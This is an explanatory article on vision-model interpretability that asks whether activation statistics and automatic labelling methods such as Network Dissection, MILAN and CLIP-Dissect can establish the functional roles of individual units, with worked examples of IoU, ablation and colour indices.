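# Can cheap image statistics validly assign functional roles to units in vision models?

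## What a unit is and what it means to give it a role

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image as input and returns information about it, most often a class such as "goldfish" or "tennis ball". It computes many thousands of intermediate numbers along the way. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how such models work inside, have long tried to describe these numbers in plain words, reporting for example that one part of a network detects texture, green or dogs. To support such a claim, they usually run a large set of images through the network, note which ones activate the part strongly, and work out what those images have in common. An image statistic is a number computed this way from pixels, people's annotations or recorded activity, without changing the network. Image statistics are easy to compute, but it is harder to tell whether they can reveal what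 a part of the network is *for*, partly because "detects" can mean several different things.

### From pixels to activation maps

Much of the work on labelling concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs). These networks take a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The first layer has a set of small filters, each a block of weights a few pixels wide. The network slides each filter across the image. At every position it multiplies the filter's weights by the pixel values beneath them, adds up the products and, in most designs, replaces a negative total with zero. The results form a new grid called the activation map, with one value per position. A filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right half gives large values at vertical edges with the bright side on the left, and zero over blank sky.

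A layer has many filters, each of which produces a map, and a filter together with its map is called a channel. *ChannelExplorer* (2025) pictures a layer's output as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and one for the channels. Each filter in the next layer takes the whole cube as input, so it can combine a vertical edge in one map with a horizontal edge in another and respond to corners. The maps usually shrink from layer to layer, and each value in a later map depends on a larger patch of the original image. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes the resulting progression from edges in early layers to complex textures in the middle and object-like patterns at the end, with some intermediate channels that are hard to describe in words. The last layers turn the maps into one score per class.

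A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer, or one neuron of another kind of layer, labelled as a whole. Using channels is partly a matter of convenience. A channel contains one neuron for every position on its map, and the textbook chapter *Learned Features* recommends channels because a network can have millions of neurons, too many to inspect individually. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit more broadly, as any single-valued function of the input, including a weighted combination of neurons.

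Vision transformers, the other main family, have no sliding filters of this kind after the input stage. They cut the image into square patches (16 pixels on a side in the model ViT-B/16), turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and update all the tokens layer by layer, mixing information between them. A neuron in such a model gives one value per token, and *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) records each of these values. *LINE* (2026), a method for labelling neurons automatically, instead pools each layer's output so that every neuron has one value per image. Pooling discards position, and the kind of pooling affects how images are ranked. If a channel responds faintly across a whole lawn in one photograph and sharply to a single leaf in another, averaging may rank the lawn first, while taking the maximum ranks the leaf first.

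### Recording a unit and silencing it

The images on which researchers record a unit in order to label it form the probe dataset. They may reuse the model's own training or validation images, or assemble a special collection that people have annotated. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, put most labelling methods into one formula. Let *f(x)* be the unit's activation on image *x*, and let *c(x)* be the probability, between 0 and 1, that some concept is present in *x*. The label is then

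$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in C} \; \mathrm{sim}(f, c; D)$$

where *C* is a list of candidate concepts, *D* is the probe dataset and sim is any score of agreement, such as a correlation or intersection over union (the area that two regions share, divided by the area that they cover together). The formula always returns a winner, however poor the fit, and the winner always comes from the list.

Yan and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the winning concept can fall short of the best one on the list. If the score is plain accuracy, the list has 1,000 concepts and the probe dataset has 50,000 independently drawn images, the shortfall is at most about 0.02, with 95% confidence. Sampling error is therefore small in this case. But the "underlying function" that they want a label to capture is the mapping from image to activation. More images help estimate that mapping more precisely, but they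 give no information about what later layers do with the activation.

The formula builds on the older idea of selectivity, which is how much more strongly a unit responds to one kind of input than to others. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, trace its use to neuroscience, where experimenters recorded one cell at a time and looked for the stimulus it responded to most strongly. Barrett and colleagues add that neuroscientists concentrated on sharply tuned single neurons partly because their instruments could do little else. Later studies found that such neurons were relatively uncommon and that cells with ambiguous tuning often carried a good deal of information about the task.

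Ablation is the complementary procedure. The experimenter sets the unit's output to zero or another fixed value, runs the images again and measures what the network can no longer do. For a channel, this means overwriting the whole map. Ablation is easy in an artificial network but hard to do to a single neuron in a living brain. A drop in accuracy alone does not show what role the unit plays. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) points out that zeroing a neuron measures its importance but does not identify which concept it encodes. Leavitt and Morcos caution that, because the network was trained with the unit present, ablation tests how the finished network performs without it and cannot settle whether the network had to learn such a unit in the first place.

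### Three claims in one label

Someone who calls a channel a "texture unit" may mean any of the following.

- Texture drives the unit. Add texture to an image, change nothing else, and the activation rises.
- Texture can be read out from the unit. An observer who knows only the activation can guess, better than chance, whether the image contains texture.
- The network uses the unit to process texture. Later layers depend on the unit for the part of the task that needs texture, so altering the unit damages that part.

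Only the claim about use assigns a functional role. Philosophers call this kind of role a "Cummins-style" function, which *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery, 2023) describes as the way a part causally influences the larger system to which it belongs. A part has a function in this sense because of its downstream effects, regardless of what activates it.

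Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose green drives a channel and texture does not, but most green things in the probe dataset are textured, like leaves and lawns. An observer can then read texture from the channel quite well, although texture has no effect on it. Or suppose texture does drive the channel, but so do faces, wheels and printed text. A high activation is then weak evidence of texture.

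The distinction between information that can be read out and information that is used has a longer history. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticize the inference from "we can decode this information from neural activity" to "this activity represents it", which they call the decoder's dictum. For example, researchers decode the direction of motion from brain scans more reliably in the primary visual cortex, where fewer than half of the neurons are sensitive to motion, than in area MT+, where most cells encode its direction. A decoder picks up any signal that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

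*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) shows the same gap in an artificial network trained to report either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a context signal. Ablating the single axis of internal activity that best predicted each variable reduced accuracy by less than 0.5% on both tasks, in all ten training runs. Larger subspaces, chosen for whether they were sufficient to perform the task, did recover the causal structure. This was a small laboratory task that did not involve photographs, but it shows that the best predictor of a variable need not be the part the network relies on.

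What activates a unit can also differ from how the network uses it. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) borrows two terms from neuroscience to describe this difference. A unit's receptive field is what it is sensitive to in the input, and its projective field is its effect on the output. Activations reveal only the receptive field. The team estimated how much each channel in ResNet-50, a standard CNN, contributes to the score of the network's top class, and found that a highly active channel can lower that score. A channel that responds to dog fur might therefore serve as evidence against some class, and looking at the dog photographs that activate it would not show this.

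Everyday scientific vocabulary does little to distinguish these claims. Favela and Machery surveyed 736 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers about descriptions of brain recordings. The scientists readily accepted "responds to" and "processes", but on average neither agreed nor disagreed with "represents". Evidence that the brain area played a part in a wider network did not detectably change their use of "represents", even though this is the evidence that bears on function.

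### From statistic to role: four premises

To get from an image statistic to a functional role, a researcher needs four premises.

1. The statistic measures the property that the label names.
2. The property describes the unit's whole range of activity.
3. The unit has one role.
4. The network uses the unit for what it responds to.

Premise 1 depends on how the property is defined. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) defines texture as a region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, so many bottles side by side are a texture but a single bottle is not. A researcher who scores "texture" by the amount of fine detail in a patch is measuring something else, since a bicycle wheel with thin spokes has plenty of fine detail but is not a texture under this definition. Correlations within the probe dataset can also lead a researcher to mistake one property for another.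 Yan and colleagues imagine a chest X-ray model with a neuron labelled "lung opacity" that actually responds to markings specific to one hospital.

Premise 2 matters because researchers often label a unit from its top-activating images alone. Twenty images out of 50,000 are 0.04% of the record, and the rest includes all the moderate activations, which later layers also receive.

Premise 3 fails for a polysemantic unit, one that responds to several unrelated things. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) summarises a theoretical reason to expect such units, the hypothesis that models contain many more features than neurons and store them along directions that span multiple neurons. If the hypothesis is right, a one-word label on a single neuron can be accurate and still leave out most of what the neuron does.

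Premise 4, the step from a unit's response to its use, has some support. Training changes weights only through their effect on the network's error, so a very clean response to dogs is unlikely to be pure accident. This is a fair reason to expect the unit to have some use, but a much weaker reason to expect the use that the label names. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, consider the evidence on vision models mixed, because selectivity has predicted a unit's importance poorly but interventions have confirmed functional roles for some interpretable units. They add that showing that a component matters still leaves open which operation it performs.

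Better statistics and better-chosen images can test premises 1 and 2 without changing the network, but they cannot establish premise 4. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule, taken from the causal theorist Judea Pearl, that evidence that two things are associated does not justify a claim about what happens when someone changes one of them.

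### Why the cheap route attracts

One pass over the probe dataset records every unit in the network, but ablation needs a separate pass for each altered network. A late layer of VGG, another standard CNN, has 512 channels. Ablating them one at a time takes 512 passes, ablating every pair takes 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816, and ablating every triple takes more than 22 million. With a probe dataset of 50,000 images and hardware that processes 1,000 images a second, recording takes 50 seconds, the single ablations take about seven hours, and the pairs take about 76 days.

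Pairs matter because two units can carry the same signal, in which case removing both may badly hurt performance even though removing either one may do nothing. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) therefore remove units in many combinations and average each unit's effect over them. In one small digit classifier with 200 hidden neurons, trained without any penalty on large weights, accuracy was still 50% after they removed the 40 neurons that contributed most. Guessing would give about 10%.

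Seven hours is not much, though, and an experimenter can shorten it by storing the output of the earlier layers and rerunning only the later ones. At the estimation stage, Melander and colleagues replace separate ablations with gradients, which measure how the output changes with small changes inside the network. This lets them estimate the contributions of all of a layer's channels together, in ten steps per image. Computing time therefore explains why people skip exhaustive tests of combinations, but it is a poor reason to skip single ablations on a model of this size.

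### One channel, four readings

Suppose the images that most strongly activate a hypothetical channel show lawns, hedges, a football pitch and moss on a wall, all green and finely detailed. The channel could be detecting green, grass, fine texture or outdoor scenes. Real units can be ambiguous too. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), four labelling methods gave a single ResNet-50 unit the labels "grass", "habitat", "the edges of things" and "oceanic and celestial scenes".

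We can test two readings against each other with a pair of images on which their predictions differ. More photographs of lawns will not help, because all four readings predict a strong response to them.

| Readings to separate | Images to show | What the activations would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Green or grass | A smooth green wall; a parched yellow lawn | The wall alone favours green, the lawn alone favours grass |
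| Green or fine texture | A smooth green wall; grey gravel | The wall alone favours green, the gravel alone favours texture |
| Green or outdoor scene | A green-painted room; a desert | The room alone favours green, the desert alone favours outdoors |
| Grass or fine texture | A few broad blades of grass; a woollen jumper in close-up | The blades alone favour grass, the jumper alone favours texture |
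| Grass or outdoor scene | A pot of grass on a kitchen table; a city street | The pot alone favours grass, the street alone favours outdoors |
| Fine texture or outdoor scene | A woollen jumper indoors; a smooth snowfield | The jumper alone favours texture, the snowfield alone favours outdoors |

Editing the original images can help check these comparisons. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) removes colour by converting images to greyscale, and weakens texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail while keeping strong edges. The paper measures the accuracy of whole networks, but an experimenter can apply the same edits and measure one channel's activation. If the channel stops responding to greyscale images but still responds to smoothed ones, green is the better reading; the opposite result favours fine texture. If each edit on its own stops the response,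 the channel may need green and fine detail together, which none of the four labels covers. Edited images are also unlike ordinary training data, so a fall in activation may be partly due to their unfamiliarity.

Suppose every comparison shows that the channel responds most to green. The experimenter then knows what drives the channel, but not what the network does with it. If the network uses the channel to process colour, zeroing it should do the most harm where colour decides the class, as with limes and lemons, and little harm elsewhere. Zeroing it might instead leave limes and lemons as distinct as before but cause the network to classify photographs of lawns as billiard tables. "Green" would then correctly describe what the channel responds to, but the channel's role would be to help rule out indoor scenes.

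## Naming units by the image regions that activate them

A person can look at the lawns, hedges and moss that activate one unit and suggest a name for it, but a network has thousands of units. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the naming. It finds the parts of each image where a unit is most active, compares them with regions already marked as "grass", "leg" or "striped", and names the unit after the concept whose regions overlap most with them. Many later labelling methods extend this one or use it as their baseline.

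### From activation map to label

The probe dataset, Broden (short for "broadly and densely labeled"), merges five older image collections. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account by much the same team, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) count 1,197 concepts in Broden. They list 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 object parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. These add up to more than the total, presumably because some words belong to two categories. Most objects, parts and materials are labelled pixel by pixel. Scene and texture labels cover whole images, and a program gave every pixel one of the 11 colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

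For each unit, the method then works as follows.

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of all the values in these maps exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotations by bilinear interpolation, which fills each gap with a weighted average of the nearest values.
4. Mark a pixel as active if its enlarged value reaches the threshold.
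5. Compute the intersection over union (IoU) of the active pixels with each concept.
6. Keep the concept with the highest IoU. If the score exceeds 0.04, call the unit a detector for that concept.

For unit *k* and concept *c*, the score is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

where *M<sub>k</sub>(x)* is the set of active pixels in image *x* and *L<sub>c</sub>(x)* is the set of pixels labelled *c*. The five collections did not all annotate the same things, so the sums include only images with at least one label from the same category as *c*. A unit is therefore not penalised for responding to stripes in a photograph where nobody labelled textures.

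The enlargement in step 3 limits how precisely a unit can match an outline. In the last convolutional layers of VGG-16, a map has 14 × 14 values for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, so each value covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels.

The cut-off of 0.04 is a convention. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed how many detectors each network had but not how the networks ranked. This supports the paper's comparisons between networks, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular unit with a score of 0.045 really detects lamps.

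### What a score of 0.04 means

Suppose a unit is active on 5,000 of the scored pixels, a concept covers 60,000, and the two overlap on 2,500. Their union is 5,000 + 60,000 − 2,500 = 62,500 pixels, so IoU is 2,500 / 62,500 = 0.04. This equals the cut-off, so the unit would need one more shared pixel to count as a detector.

Half of the unit's 5,000 active pixels lie on the concept, but they cover only about 4% of it. If the active pixels are 0.5% of the total, there are a million scored pixels and the concept covers 6% of them. Activity scattered at random would then share about 300 pixels with the concept, and the actual overlap is more than eight times as large. A score of 0.04 can therefore reflect a real association even though the concept leaves half of the unit's strongest activity unexplained.

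Large concepts cannot score well, even with a perfect unit. Let *N* be the number of scored pixels. Assume that the unit is active on 0.005*N* of them and that the concept covers *pN*, with *p* greater than 0.005. The intersection cannot be larger than the active region, and the union cannot be smaller than the concept, so

$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{0.005N}{pN} = \frac{0.005}{p}$$

The unit reaches this ceiling only if every active pixel lies on the concept. In the worked example, the ceiling is 0.005 / 0.06, or about 0.083. It falls to 0.04 for a concept that covers 12.5% of the pixels, so no larger concept can pass. A concept can also be too small to pass. When *p* is below 0.005, IoU cannot exceed *p* / 0.005, which rules out any concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels.

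This derivation assumes that the unit is active on 0.5% of the scored pixels. The threshold guarantees roughly that share over the whole of Broden, but the score for a texture uses only the images with texture labels. A unit that responds to woven cloth might be active on 2% of the pixels in those images, and its ceiling for any texture that covers more than 2% of them would be four times as high. For colours the assumption is nearly exact, because every pixel has a colour name. The eleven colours cover 9.1% of the pixels each on average, which gives a ceiling of 0.055. A colour that covers more than an eighth of the pixels could never become a label, even for a unit that responded only to that colour.

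The dependence on size can also determine which of two true labels the method chooses. Suppose grass covers 50,000 of a million pixels and football pitches, which are all grass, cover 5,000. A unit is active on 5,000 grass pixels, half of them on pitches. "Grass" scores 5,000 / 50,000 = 0.10, while "pitch" scores 2,500 / 7,500 = 0.33. The method names the unit "pitch", although all of the unit's strongest activity is on grass and only half is on pitches.

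### Whether people accept the labels

Bau and colleagues checked the labels on a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places. AlexNet is an early CNN with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5). In an earlier project, three people had written short phrases describing each unit's top-activating patches. A unit counted as interpretable if raters confirmed that the chosen phrase was valid. Raters then saw 15 images with the unit's most active regions highlighted, along with either the human-written phrase or the automatic label, and judged whether it described most of the patches. They did not know which kind of description they were judging.

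The last three columns break down the results for the automatic labels by type of unit, from the fuller account by Zhou and colleagues.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Human phrase accepted | Automatic label accepted | Colour units | Texture units | Object units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% | 44% | 26% | 0% (2 units) |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% | 53% | 58% | 59% |
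| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% | 55% | 42% | 57% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% | 42% | 54% | 65% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% | 67% | 39% | 75% |

This is a respectable result at conv5 for a method that needs no human judgement once the dataset exists. However, the percentages exclude units that people could not describe. If those also count as failures, raters accepted labels for about 22% of all units at conv1 and 54% at conv5.

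Low-level labels did worst mainly because Broden has no words for many low-level features. It has texture names such as "chequered" but none for the edges at particular angles that activate many first-layer filters, so the method has to pick the nearest available word. It labelled one conv4 unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where people saw windows. Broden's texture labels probably add to the problem because they apply to whole images, so the overlap cannot show which part of a striped photograph activated the unit.

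People also find simple patterns hard to name. Raters accepted only 68% of the human-written phrases for texture units at conv1. At conv5, they accepted 96% of the human-written phrases for texture units and 39% of the automatic ones, so good descriptions of those textures evidently existed and the method failed to find them.

### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues tested whether, with 1,197 concepts to choose from, almost any mixture of channels would match one. They rotated conv5 by multiplying its 256 channels by a random orthogonal matrix *Q*, which replaces each channel with a weighted mixture of all 256 and keeps all the information, and then ran the labelling procedure on the mixtures. The number of unique detectors, meaning different concepts matched by at least one unit, fell by 80%. Partial rotations gave smaller falls.

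The result is good evidence that single channels are special. If recognisable concepts lay along every direction in the layer's activity, the mixtures would have matched about as many concepts as the original channels did. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on places and one on objects, and found a marked drop in both. The fifth of the detectors that remained is also a useful baseline, because it shows how often arbitrary mixtures get labels.

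But the rotation does not make the network worse at its task. If the original network computes *g(f(x))*, where *f* is everything up to conv5 and *g* is the rest, then a network that computes *g(Qᵀr)* from the rotated activity *r = Qf(x)* gives the same outputs. Zhou and colleagues also retrained the upper layers from scratch and reached 51.9% accuracy on the original channels and 51.7% on the rotated ones. A layer can lose most of its nameable units and remain equally useful, so the test cannot show that later layers need a "lamp" channel to use information about lamps. It also doesn't show whether a well-matched unit has only one role.

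Some of the mixtures looked like excellent head detectors when judged by their top-activating patches but matched heads less well over the whole dataset, which bears on labels that people give by eye.

### Labels and training

The labels also change with training in ways that fit the task, which random matches would not do. A network trained to add colour to grey images, and so never given colour as input, had almost no colour detectors. Object and part detectors started to appear in AlexNet after about 10,000 steps of training on places.

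Zhou and colleagues also took a network trained on objects and trained it further on places. Of its 256 conv5 units, 139 kept their labels. One of the others changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and its best labels in between were "white" and "crystalline". Among the 117 units whose labels changed, 47 kept a similar type of shape, 31 a similar texture and 18 similar colours, while only 13 kept a similar type of object. A visual property probably described the responses of some of these units better than the object name did, although further training also changed the units themselves.

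### Masks from a model and labels from logic

The 2017 method works only on images whose objects someone has outlined by hand, which is slow. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) replaced the annotators with a segmentation model, a network that assigns concepts to pixels. This let them use any photographs and score each unit against 1,825 concepts. Many of the extra concepts are the top, bottom, left or right half of an object. They also raised the share of active pixels from 0.5% to 1%, which doubles the ceiling to 0.01/*p*. A concept can therefore cover up to a quarter of the pixels before it becomes impossible to detect.

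The segmentation model also makes mistakes, with a mean IoU of 23.4% on objects and 28.8% on parts. But a label can be good even when its IoU is low. One unit in a scene classifier matched airplanes with an IoU of 9.0%, yet a simple threshold on its activation separated airplanes from other objects in a different photograph dataset with 85.6% balanced accuracy, which weights both groups equally. The network's training labels included "runway" and "hangar" but not "airplane". The paper also reports ablation experiments, which are a separate test from the labelling.

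The vocabulary was still fixed, because the segmentation model recognised only the concepts in its training data. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) removed that restriction by using segmentation models that accept any list of words. For the strongest activations of 512 units in a scene classifier, the average IoU was 0.079 with masks from these models and 0.070 with human masks. The slightly higher score need not mean better labels, since the segmentation model and the network under study could confuse the same concepts. The user must still think of the right words to put in the list.

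A single-word label can also be too narrow. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, label units with formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They cannot try every formula, so they use beam search, which starts with single concepts, extends the ten best formulas by one concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats. One unit in their scene classifier had the Network Dissection label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The best ten-concept formula scored 0.17. It joined bullrings with pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, and excluded football fields and railings, so the unit evidently responds to sports fields in general.

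Across 512 units, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten. Some rise was inevitable, because each unit is assigned its highest-scoring formula and the shorter formulas remain candidates when longer ones are allowed. Mu and Andreas's manual inspection of 128 units is more informative. They judged that 69% had learned some meaningful combination and that the rest responded to at least some unrelated things.

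Formulas can assign more than one concept to a unit, but they still use Broden's labels and the top 0.5% of activations. One unit's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The unit detects vertical rails, but Broden has no label for them, so the search combined labels for things that have them.

Later work fixed some of the remaining weaknesses. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) labels several ranges of a unit's activation separately, instead of only the highest. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, wrote an algorithm that always finds the formula with the highest IoU under the usual restrictions on its form. They found that beam search had missed this formula for 10–40% of units when concepts overlapped. The formula is still subject to every bias of IoU, including the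 one against large concepts.

### Descriptions without masks

Methods based on IoU require masks that show where a concept appears in each image. *CoSy* (2024), a framework for evaluating written labels, notes that this requirement also limits compositional labels mainly to convolutional units. Two methods from 2022 do not need masks.

MILAN, the method in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), writes a phrase instead of choosing from a list. Its makers showed people the 15 top-activating images for each of about 20,000 units in seven models, with the active regions marked, and collected three descriptions per unit. They used these to train one model that estimates how likely a person is to give description *d* for a set of regions *E*, and another that estimates how common *d* is for units in general. MILAN looks for the description with the highest value of

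$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

with λ set to 0.2. The second term penalises phrases such as "objects" that would suit almost any unit. This lets the method produce labels like "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", which no list of object names would contain.

On networks left out of its training, MILAN agreed with human descriptions better than the older methods did. For AlexNet trained on ImageNet, it scored 0.38 on a measure of similarity in meaning, against 0.24 for Network Dissection and 0.01 for compositional labels. The comparison favours MILAN somewhat, because it was trained on the same kind of descriptions it had to match, while compositional labels join concepts with AND and OR and so don't read like human descriptions.

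MILAN describes units in free text, so it needs no fixed vocabulary, but it still depends on annotated examples. It described one unit that responded to brass instruments, among other things, as "noodle dishes". It also still describes only a unit's strongest responses. The MILAN paper warns that its descriptions are partial and possibly noisy, and that the image regions it uses do not fully characterise what a unit does in the network.

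*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) needs no annotation. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned images so that a picture and a matching text receive similar lists of numbers. The method scores every probe image against every word on a list using CLIP, records the unit's average activation on each image, and picks the word whose scores best match those activations. The method accepts any set of images and words, and the standard list has 20,000 common English words. Labelling five layers of ResNet-50 took under four minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and more than four hours for Network Dissection.

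Oikarinen and Weng measured accuracy on the final layer, where each unit's role is known because it gives the score for one class. On 267 such units in a scene classifier, CLIP-Dissect found the exact class name for 58% and Network Dissection for 44%, although only Network Dissection used human annotations. Accuracy depends heavily on how scores are compared with unit activity. On ResNet-50's final layer, with the 1,000 class names as the word list, a simple cosine similarity over all the images was right for 16% of units. The preferred measure, which uses only the 100 images that activate a unit most and marks down words that suit many units, was right for 95%.

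Those results may not carry over to hidden units, which need not correspond to any word. On average, the labels were a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen units. CLIP-Dissect also discards where in the image a unit is active, which makes low-level patterns harder to identify, and it cannot recognise concepts that CLIP has not learned. With a probe set of small photographs that included no dogs, it still gave the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog units in the final layer. This is impressive, but it also means that a label can name something the network was not shown during the test.

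The paper also offers one piece of evidence that ResNet-50 uses some hidden units for what they respond to. Hidden units tend to have larger weights to the classes that their labels resemble, and these weights determine how each unit affects each class score. The correlation is weak, though, at 0.12 over all two million weights and 0.26 over the 50,000 largest.

### Subtracting what similar images share

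If a unit responds to cardboard boxes and many of the boxes in the probe dataset have cats in them, any of these methods may label it "cat". *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by pairing each top-activating image with a similar one that activates the unit less than average. For example, a photograph of a cat in a box might be paired with one of a cat on a sofa. This is similar to using a painted green wall to test whether a unit responds to green or to grass, but it is automated and limited to existing photographs.

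The pairs help in two ways. A model that can read images looks at both sets and proposes labels for what only the active set contains. The scoring step then works with CLIP's lists of numbers, treated as vectors of length one. If *a* is the vector for a top-activating image and *b* the vector for its partner, the method replaces *a* with

$$a - \gamma \langle a, b \rangle b$$

where ⟨*a*, *b*⟩ measures how far the two vectors point the same way. With γ = 1 this removes everything in *a* that lies along *b*, and smaller values remove less. The method averages the results, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and picks the label whose vector fits best.

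Older methods labeled one unit "spider" or "garden spider", while the contrastive method labeled it "spider web". "Spider web" was the better label, because images generated from it activated the unit more strongly and one of the photographs that most activated the unit showed a web with no spider. Bouanani and colleagues applied the same generated-image test to 200 units in each of four models. In ResNet-50, images generated from the contrastive labels activated units to 34.4% of their maximum on average, against 31.1% for CLIP-Dissect labels. In ResNet-101, the gap was one percentage point, smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. This test is more demanding than overlap because it uses new images made from the label alone.

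Subtraction can also remove the correct label. One unit responded to elephants, and its partner images showed other animals in the same surroundings. The method subtracted so much of what animals have in common that it chose "elephant tree", a plant. Setting γ to 0.5 gave "African elephant". On photographs of skin lesions, where CLIP represented the paired images almost identically, full subtraction did worse than CLIP-Dissect. The method reduces confusion between things that occur together, but it still depends on top-activating images and on CLIP's measure of image similarity. Bouanani and colleagues did not ask people whether its labels were good.

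## Sorting units by colour, edge and frequency statistics

Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect all get their words from people, through annotated pixels, written descriptions or captions. A simpler approach is to compute a number from the pixels of the patches that activate a unit, such as how colourful or finely detailed they are. This needs no words, so it avoids the gaps in a vocabulary like Broden's, but a researcher must still choose which properties to compute and where to divide the categories.

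### Scoring a unit for colour

Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, score each unit for colour as follows.

1. Collect up to 100 patches that activate the unit to at least 70% of its maximum.
2. Average them pixel by pixel, giving more weight to those with higher activations. The result is one small picture, the "neuron feature".
3. Treat the colour of each pixel in this picture as a point in a space with three axes, one of which runs through the greys from black to white.
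4. Find the direction in which the points spread out most (their first principal component). Pixels on which the patches agree count for more.
5. Measure the angle between this direction and the grey axis, and divide it by 90 degrees.

If **v** is the main direction and **b** is the grey axis, the colour selectivity index is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{90^\circ} \arccos\left(\frac{|\mathbf{b} \cdot \mathbf{v}|}{\|\mathbf{b}\| \, \|\mathbf{v}\|}\right)$$

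It is 0 if the picture varies only in brightness and 1 if it varies only in colour.

Suppose every patch shows a red dot, with red, green and blue values of (200, 40, 40), on a grey background of (120, 120, 120). The average contains only these two colours, so the main direction is the line between them, (80, −80, −80). The grey axis is (1, 1, 1). The cosine of the angle between the line and the grey axis is 80 / (80√3 × √3) = 1/3, so the angle is 70.5 degrees and the index is 0.78.

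Now suppose a second unit responds equally to red, green and blue dots, with values of (200, 40, 40), (40, 200, 40) and (40, 40, 200). Averaging the patches gives the dot a value of (200 + 40 + 40) / 3, or about 93, in each channel. The neuron feature is therefore a dark grey dot on a lighter grey background, and the index is 0, although each patch alone would score 0.78.

Rafegas and colleagues intend this result, because the index measures selectivity for one particular colour. A unit can therefore score 0 and still depend on colour. The second unit, for example, might respond to coloured dots and never to grey ones.

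Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk, in *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, use a definition that would catch it. They call a unit colour-sensitive if its average activation changes significantly when they convert the images to greyscale. They then show it single-hue images, varying the hue to find which one activates it most. This takes a few more passes through the network than the index does, but it tests whether colour affects the unit's activation, while the index only describes the patches that activate the unit most.

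Rafegas and colleagues applied their index to VGG-M, a CNN with five convolutional layers, trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. About 40% of units in the first layer, 30% in the second and 20% in deeper layers were colour-selective. These shares depend on the threshold the researcher chooses, because the index is a continuous score.

In a separate test, converting photographs to greyscale raised the network's error rate from 27.5% to 51.1%. The network as a whole clearly relies on colour, but this does not show that it relies on the units with high scores. Some of the increase may have occurred because grey photographs were unfamiliar to the network.

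The paper's second index uses class labels. If a unit's *N* top patches come from *M* classes, its class selectivity is (*N* − *M*) / (*N* − 1). This score rises with depth. In the last convolutional layer, the 100 top patches for more than half of the units came from fewer than about 40 classes, and one unit responded to ladybirds.

### Local variance, high-frequency energy and edges

Three other measures describe the detail in a greyscale image. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* uses versions of them to check how much texture or shape its edits remove. A researcher could also compute the first two on a unit's top-activating patches.

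Local variance measures how much brightness varies within small neighbourhoods. Divide the image *x* into *N* non-overlapping windows *w*, each *k* pixels wide, and average their variances:

$$\mathrm{LV}(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{Var}(w_{i,j})$$

High-frequency energy measures how much of the pattern consists of rapid alternation. A Fourier transform rewrites the image as a sum of waves, and |*X(u, v)*|² is the energy of the wave that repeats *u* times across the image and *v* times down it. If *H* is the set of waves whose distance from the point (0, 0) is greater than a chosen radius *r*, a common form of the ratio is

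$$\mathrm{HFE}(x) = \frac{\sum_{(u,v) \in H} |X(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{(u,v) \neq (0,0)} |X(u,v)|^2}$$

The lower sum leaves out (0, 0), which represents only the average brightness.

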